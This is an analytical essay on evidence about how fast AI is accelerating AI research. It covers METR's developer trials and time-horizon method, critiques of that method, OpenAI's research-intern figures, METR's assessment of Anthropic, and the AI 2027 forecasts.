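| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 of them, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
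| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these estimates alone don't establish that AI helped. METR thinks it probably did, and that the true speed-up was larger than estimated, because the developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

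Leaving out a few such tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each by hand and four hours each with AI. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 36, a saving of 55%. If the developer left out the two long tasks, METR would measure a saving of 20%.

Other people did not take part. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some of them off, but it thinks the main reason was that they expected more from AI than before. One developer who did take part finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Timing the work had also become harder, because developers who used AI agents often did something else while they waited.

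Some of the missing savings may be worth less than they look. A developer who can finish a 20-hour task in two hours with AI may take on work that would not have been worth doing by hand. AI then appears to save 18 hours, but the developer would never have spent those hours on it. Some of METR's participants said that they chose different kinds of task when they had agents.

METR could avoid part of the problem by assigning each person to work with or without AI on every task, since nobody could then hold back individual tasks. But the people who value AI most would be even less likely to sign up.

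### What researchers believe about their own speed-up

In the 2025 trial, the developers had just done the work themselves, but on average they were still wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. This is a reason to distrust the much larger self-reported speed-ups that AI companies now claim. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

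We can't correct such claims by dividing them by 1.5, because that factor comes from 16 people using older tools. The error may be larger or smaller now that an agent can finish a whole task by itself.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. Framing the question as a trade-off makes a careless answer less likely. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 101 respondents.

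If a team would just as soon lose 40% of its people as lose its agents, it must believe that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, a speed-up of about 1.7 per person. The team's answer about compute allows a check. In the Cobb-Douglas formula for labour and experiment compute, losing 40% of the labour slows research as much as losing 30% of the compute if labour's exponent is about 0.41, which is between the values of 0.33 and 0.55 that researchers have proposed. Either loss would reduce the team's pace to 81% of what it is now, so the agents make its research overall only about 1.2 times as fast.

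This is a rough calculation from hypothetical answers, and it assumes the alternative is having no agents. Still, it shows how researchers can value agents very highly while overall progress speeds up only a little.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports another internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The poll is strong evidence that they like the new model, but it doesn't measure how much faster they work.

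### How METR measures time horizons

With trials so difficult, much of the evidence now comes from tests of what AI can do alone. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answer to each one. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it relies on estimates. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

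**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

**80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)**

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. METR (2026) cautions that the 80% horizon is therefore not a fully independent measurement.

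The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

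Time horizons have grown exponentially, but the rate depends on where the trend starts. In January 2026 METR gave these doubling times for the 50% horizon:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

The choice of rate greatly affects forecasts based on the trend. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon after two years would be about 160 hours at the slowest rate, or a month of full-time work, and about 3,500 hours at the fastest, or nearly two years of full-time work.

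*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that was meant to allow for this uncertainty. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster chose a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, but by March considered this too low.

METR's tasks have since become too easy to measure the best models well. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the estimated horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an uncertainty interval of 5 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain. When METR introduced the current set, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take them eight hours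 or more.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Growth is still exponential on some abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models do worse where the work requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which experiments are worth running takes judgement too, so the curve for checkable tasks probably overstates how much of AI research these models could do alone.

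### Critics of the time horizon

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's times for humans are far too long. Each task had only about three successful human attempts, mostly by people METR's staff knew professionally. METR paid them by the hour, and only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed, so most had little reason to hurry. They also did not know the code. When METR compared such contractors with its own engineers on problems from METR's software, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

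METR accepts that its times are longer than an expert would need. It recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. An error in the scale also does not affect the trend. If every human time is ten times too long, the true horizon is a tenth of the published one, but it doubles just as often. At one doubling every 131 days, the true horizon would reach the current published figure in about 14 months.

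Witkin answers that the error may vary by task. An expert can't save much time on a task that takes anyone a minute, but may save a great deal on a long one. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the published horizon rose 180-fold, from 4 minutes to 12 hours. If METR overstated human times by a factor of 5 at the 4-minute end and 18 at the 12-hour end, the true increase was 50-fold, and each doubling took about a third longer than the graph shows. The horizon would still be growing, but more slowly. METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times, so they don't cover this possibility.

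Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian, made a more technical criticism in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026). METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

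Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted success better than METR's on tasks they had held back for testing. Most of the improvement was for models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods give almost the same results for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Their result is more worrying for forecasts that extend the curve to tasks of weeks or months. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond the 30 hours that METR's longest tasks take. If difficulty levels off again beyond that point, horizons could shoot up while AI improves only a little, and if it rises more steeply, horizons could stall even though AI is improving as fast as before.

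They also noticed that an AI tends to get the same result each time it repeats a task. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. After an agent fails at a task, its chance of succeeding on another try is therefore lower than its average success rate.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI has published figures about the work its researchers give to AI, which avoids the problem of artificial tasks. Finance.ua's *OpenAI заявила, что создала ИИ-стажера, способного самостоятельно проводить исследования* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028.

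On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its first goal, building an AI intern. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This counts as a forecast that came true on time, but the goal was easy to meet. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may need, and OpenAI both set the goal and judged the result.

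By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, though they had more computing power too. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But only a tiny share of the agents' output was high-level planning.

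A second report, published on 18 November, has more detail on success rates. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours. For work of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates vary widely with the kind of work, according to OpenAI, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

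| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

People still supplied most of the main ideas. Researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released with the November report, some of these researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Infobae, one said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

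### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI estimates how long these tasks would take a person rather than timing people. For the September report, it had an AI agent go through records of its researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the attempt had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. It revised the method in November, but the lengths and success rates are still estimates.

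Leaving out uncertain cases probably favours tasks with a clear result, such as code that either runs or doesn't. If agents do worse on tasks that are hard to judge, as METR found, their success rate across all tasks is lower than the published one.

OpenAI warns that part of the increase since March may also come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate. In an extreme hypothetical case, agents don't improve at all, and succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks throughout. If researchers begin by delegating only inference tasks and later make monitoring 39% of what they delegate, the overall success rate still rises from 25% to 46%, which is nearly as large as the increase OpenAI reported.

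OpenAI found in September that researchers were actually handing over longer and higher-level tasks than before, which may have had the opposite effect. If people respond to better agents by giving them harder work, the success rate rises more slowly than the agents improve. To separate the agents' improvement from the change in tasks, OpenAI could give its March and October models the same set of tasks, or calculate what October's success rate would have been with March's mix of work.

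### Naam's argument that real tasks last minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents at OpenAI can handle tasks of only about 16 minutes at 80% success, even after he raises the figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Similar data from Google give nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks imply about nine hours for the AI at OpenAI, 33 times as long, and about six hours for the AI at Google, 41 times as long.

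Those hours are not direct measurements. Naam takes the models' scores on a capability index and converts them into time horizons, using a rule that five points double the 80% horizon. His minutes, however, hold up fairly well. One can fit METR's curve to OpenAI's published success rates by placing the tasks in the middle of each range, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
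| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The curve is fitted to only two success rates, so its exact agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. But the table shows how much his conclusion depends on requiring 80% success. At 50%, the same agents manage tasks of more than two hours.

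It also shows why he thinks the gap is growing. The implied 80% horizon barely changed between March and October, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend since 2023. The uneven success rates may explain this. If agents fail at most inference tasks, their average success rate across all tasks can't reach 80% until they improve at those, however good they get at monitoring.

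It also matters whose time is counted. METR's tasks take two hours for someone new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to an experienced researcher who knows the code, the same task would have a much shorter estimate. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors, and a difference of that size would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam accepts that METR's times could be up to ten times too long for this reason, but points out that his gaps are larger than tenfold.

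The tasks also differ. METR writes clear instructions and includes only tasks that a program can score. OpenAI's researchers give agents whatever they need done, which may include tasks they don't expect the agents to complete. They lose little by trying, since two thirds of the researchers run four or more agents at once at busy times. No one knows how often a human colleague would have finished the same tasks in the estimated time. If that is less than 80%, Naam is holding agents to a standard that people don't meet either.

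If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about five doublings, or a little over two years at five months each. This lag adds to the remaining work in the waiting-time formula. A widening gap would be stronger evidence against short timelines, because progress on real work would then be slower than progress on the benchmarks.

### What help is worth when the AI often fails

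An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work. Suppose a researcher gives it a task, checks the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent has failed:

**expected time = supervision + (1 − chance of success) × time by hand**

If a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and supervising the agent (briefing it and checking its work) takes 15 minutes, she needs about 2.6 hours on average at March's success rate of 23%, a speed-up of 1.2. At October's 46%, she needs just under 1.9 hours, a speed-up of 1.6. But if supervision takes an hour and a half, she needs 3.1 hours even at October's rate, slightly longer than without the agent. Developers in the 2025 trial may have lost time in this way.

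This assumes that she notices every failure. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. On the other hand, she doesn't have to start again whenever the agent gets stuck. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR has not converted time horizons into speed-ups, because it would need detailed records of how long people spend instructing agents, waiting for them and checking their work.

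So Naam's 16-minute figure doesn't show that agents contribute little to research today. It matters more for milestones that require AI to work without people, such as the superhuman AI researcher. A company can't rely on AI alone if someone has to check every task longer than a quarter of an hour.

METR has tried to measure how well AI agents do research on their own by comparing their costs with those of people. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took a person around 16 hours, or about $2,500 of labour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve on a recent record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about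 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The best of the six was cheaper than a person only for improvements that cost up to about $3,300. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after METR ran this comparison.

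## Anthropic in 2026: has AI already doubled the pace of progress?

A success rate on delegated tasks shows what AI does for one piece of work, but a timeline depends on how fast AI itself improves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses company records that outsiders normally never see to estimate that pace. It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the difference.

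### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to passages quoted by thezvi, Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused a few requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had produced.

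METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, which is some reassurance that it did not simply find what it was looking for. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's reasoning. Improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to make up for both. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, by thezvi's account.

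METR has its own ties to the industry. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it model access and free usage, which it also uses for its research (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

### One score for many tests

To compare models from 2024 and 2026, METR needed a scale that covers both. A single benchmark rarely does, because early models score almost nothing on it and later ones get nearly everything right. METR therefore used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

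The index rests on a model that psychologists use to score exams. It estimates how capable each AI is and how hard each test is at the same time, from the whole table of results:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))**

Here C is the AI's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

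If a is 0.1, an AI at 140 would get 27% on a test of difficulty 150, and an AI at 150 would get 50%. On an easier test of difficulty 110, they would get 95% and 98%. Their scores differ by 23 percentage points on the hard test and only 3 on the easy one, but both results are consistent with a ten-point gap between the AIs. As old tests become too easy, analysts can add harder ones and keep the same scale.

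### Scores rising 1.9 times as fast

Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Much of the evidence comes from models the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three of them. Anthropic finished training what METR calls Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Brinsa reports that METR dated models by when most of Anthropic's employees could use them, so the graph can include models that never go on sale.

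These models help show whether the trend has changed or the company made one large leap. From the released models alone, one can argue that Claude Mythos was a leap and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. Suppose the old rate was 10 points a year and the company gained 19 points in the last year. It would gain another 19 next year if the rate has changed for good, but only 10 if 9 of those points came from a leap. In the second case, a forecaster who extended the faster trend would soon be badly wrong. The newer models continued the faster trend, which makes a lasting change more plausible, though three models over a few months can't rule out that the pace will fall back.

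The confidence interval is too narrow because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

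The index is this sensitive because nothing outside the tests determines how much harder one task is than another, so the analyst has to assume it. The newest models differ from their predecessors mainly on the hardest tasks. If the analyst assumes that those tasks are much harder than the rest, solving them earns many points and progress appears to accelerate. If the assumed gap is smaller, the same answers earn fewer points and the line looks straighter. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar problem in METR's time horizons, where equal steps on the graph are not equally hard. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

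METR's overall judgement therefore draws on evidence besides the index, including some it could not publish. Most of the team thinks that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Some members disagreed. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

### The field as a whole sped up in 2024

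Progress had accelerated once before, when AI was doing little AI research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score of any public model began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes came around when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

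Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this more carefully on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked which best predicted the following six months, then repeated the test with more data. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

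The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not concentrated their training on this kind of problem, which might explain the difference. But the data include only about a year of models from before the change, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

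A near-doubling of the index's growth can thus come from a new training method, without feedback. Attributing METR's 1.9 to feedback requires separate evidence about the cause. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures also consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and METR notes the same limitation in its own result. If models have improved less on work that is hard to grade, the pace that matters for automating research may have risen by a factor of less than 1.9.

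The earlier acceleration also makes it easy to misapply METR's figure in the waiting-time formula. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, almost entirely after that acceleration. Suppose a milestone is 38 index points away and progress ran at 10 points a year during the baseline period. Reaching it would take 3.8 years at that pace, or two years at 1.9 times that pace. A forecaster who instead starts from the slower pace of 2022 to 2024, about 5.3 points a year, gets 7.2 years. She then has to divide by 3.6, because the pace has nearly doubled twice since then. If she divides by 1.9, she gets 3.8 years, because she has left out the earlier acceleration.

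METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase. If a normal company would have gained 12 points a year in that period and Anthropic gained 10, a rise to 19 points a year would be 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier rate but only 1.6 times the normal rate. Part of the acceleration would then be Anthropic catching up. This matters more for forecasts about AI in general, which depend on whichever developer is in front, than for forecasts about Anthropic.

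METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. The 1.9 figure is an average since October 2025, and some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months. If the pace had climbed steadily from its old level and averaged 1.9 times that level over the year, it would now be 2.8 times as fast. According to uncutnews.ch, METR adds that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effect on the real world, and that automating more research tasks may speed up progress again.

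### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply begin to increase its training compute faster. It judges that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI has since become the main cause. It roughly estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration. Brinsa notes that this figure is subjective, and that Anthropic's staff could not agree on a figure. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

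If the causes multiply one another, AI's 80% share of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and the other causes contribute 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.15 times its old pace. If AI's share were 40%, AI would contribute a factor of about 1.32 and the other causes about 1.52.

Future progress depends on how much of the current speedup comes from AI and how much from more staff and chips. A company can keep adding staff and chips only as long as it can pay for them. AI's contribution should keep growing as the models improve, unless the remaining work is hard for them to do. The argument that this feedback will shorten timelines therefore requires AI to account for a large share of the speedup.

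Computing power for experiments is the most serious rival explanation, because a company can keep the growth of its training runs steady while giving its researchers far more chips for testing ideas. The formula for labour and compute from the feedback argument gives an idea of the effect. Take compute's exponent as 0.45, and suppose that Anthropic's experiment compute has risen above its earlier trend:

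| Experiment compute, relative to its old trend | Pace of progress | Share of a doubling explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.20× | 26% |
| 2× | 1.37× | 45% |
| 3× | 1.64× | 71% |

Only growth in experiment compute beyond the old trend can help explain the doubling, since the company needed the old growth to maintain the old pace. If experiment compute is now a little over twice what the trend implied, the extra compute explains half of the doubling, so AI can't explain 80%. With Ho and Whitfill's larger exponent of about two thirds, 1.7 times the trend would be enough to explain half.

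An outsider who estimates this from a company's spending also has to assume a price for compute. Suppose Anthropic spends three times as much on experiments as its old trend implied. If the price of compute has followed its usual path, the company has three times the expected compute, which explains 71% of the doubling and leaves too little for AI to be the main cause. If a chip shortage has made compute 50% more expensive than expected, the company has only twice the expected compute, which explains 45% of the doubling, so AI could be the main cause.

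The calculation favors compute as an explanation because some of a company's progress comes from larger training runs, which extra experiments don't speed up. To double the total, experiments would have to contribute more to the rest. METR also had records that outsiders lack. It looked at experiment compute when it searched for bottlenecks, and presumably considered those figures when it settled on 80%. But readers can't check how it weighed them, and the conclusion that training compute did not cause the acceleration doesn't rule out other kinds of compute.

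METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information.

### Twelve times as productive, twice the pace

Anthropic's employees describe a much larger change. The 12-fold speed-up they reported in October was the average answer from staff using the company's most capable internal model. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that, according to The Indian Express. The answers came from informal Slack polls in which employees voted by adding emoji to a message. Nobody timed any work, so these answers deserve the same distrust as the developers' guesses in METR's 2025 trial.

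Still, the employees could be right about their own speed even if the company is progressing only twice as fast. One reason is that people report their speed on the tasks where they use AI. When METR (2026) surveyed people about the speed and value of their work, the median answers were three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. The extra experiments are probably less promising on average than the ones researchers would have run anyway, because otherwise researchers would have found time for them before.

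Another reason is the rest of the job. If AI makes two thirds of someone's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other third alone, the person becomes 2.6 times as fast overall. Labour is also only one input to research. With the exponents of 0.55 and 0.33 that researchers have proposed for labour, the effect on progress is smaller again:

| Share of work that AI makes 12× as fast | Speed-up of the person | Pace, exponent 0.55 | Pace, exponent 0.33 |
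|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 12× | 3.9× | 2.3× |
| Nine tenths | 5.7× | 2.6× | 1.8× |
| Two thirds | 2.6× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Half | 1.8× | 1.4× | 1.2× |

METR's estimates imply that AI multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7. That fits the two-thirds row of the table with one exponent and the nine-tenths row with the other. Nobody has measured the share, so the table shows only that the two numbers are compatible.

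Timing widens the gap further, because the October poll was about the newest model, but the progress of the past year came from research with older ones. If the new model helps twice as much as Mythos 5, most of the benefit has yet to appear in any finished model.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a claim by Anthropic staff that an earlier Mythos model made them four times as productive. On one literal reading, the company would be just as well off without any AI if each technical employee could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. METR (2026) was also skeptical of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, objecting to its small number of respondents, coarse answer options and question framing.

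In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as before AI coding tools became widespread. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain, since it measures quantity, not quality. But Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that the figure still implies a large effect. If the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than double researchers' output in every standard economic model he tried.

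In a formula like the one for labour and compute, eight times as much code raises a researcher's output 2.8-fold if coding has an exponent of a half, and twofold if the exponent is a third. Kwa was giving his own view, and others at METR disagree. His assumption about quality is the weak point, because an agent that writes two lines where a person would have written one doubles the line count without getting more done.

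### Anthropic's estimates, public and private

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic judged in an August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less sure of this than before, because its models had become too good for its most concrete tests.

METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating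 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

The two organisations disagree less about the numbers than this suggests. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR got its factor of two by comparing that research with the past. METR attributes a fifth of the acceleration to other causes, so its own October figures imply that AI's effect was about 1.7, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it had not reached a factor of two. METR could fairly object to the impression that a doubling was still some way off.

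The exact figure matters because Anthropic has tied parts of its safety policy to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment and said the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

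Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave a figure of 1.5 or more. According to Infobae, the figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR got 1.9 mainly because it added newer unreleased models. Some of the apparent increase over those weeks therefore came from including more models.

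### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a roughly 100-page report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a removal mattered. It acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that even the people who saw everything were unsure how to combine the evidence.

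Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

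That is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method, but a weaker one for withholding aggregate figures, such as how much faster experiment compute or research staff grew this year than last. Those figures would help outsiders test the 80% estimate without revealing a technique. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress, including where it stands against its safety policy.

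## AI 2027: a forecast with the feedback built in, and its revisions

*AI 2027* turns the feedback argument into a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, together with the forecasts behind it. A fictional American company automates first its programming and then the rest of its research, mostly within 2027. In 2025 the group revised its own forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 to earlier ones, most abruptly after METR's assessment of Anthropic.

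### From coder to researcher

The first milestone is a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as AI that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which must also choose experiments well, whereas the coder only has to carry them out.

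For each later stage, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people would need without AI, and how many times faster AI makes progress in software:

| Stage reached | Date in the scenario | Human-only work to the next stage (80% interval) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 |

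The forecast also gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. If it isn't, four years of work would take almost ten months at a constant speed-up of 5. If the speed-up instead rises smoothly from 5 to 25 as the work gets done, the same work would take just under five months, which is about as long as the wait in the scenario.

The next 19 years of work would take nine months at a speed-up of 25, or less if the speed-up keeps rising. But 380 years of work, the top of the interval, would take 15 years at the same speed-up.

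The scenario moves faster than its authors' median forecasts. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

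### Two ways to date the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the best 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and they estimated that it doubled every four and a half months. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's scale was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was six weeks.

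Their other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people up to eight hours. They forecast when AI would match the best people on it, then added time for everything the benchmark leaves out, such as handling huge codebases, working without ready-made tests, and becoming cheap and fast enough. They estimated each of these gaps in months of progress at the 2024 rate, then shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up the research.

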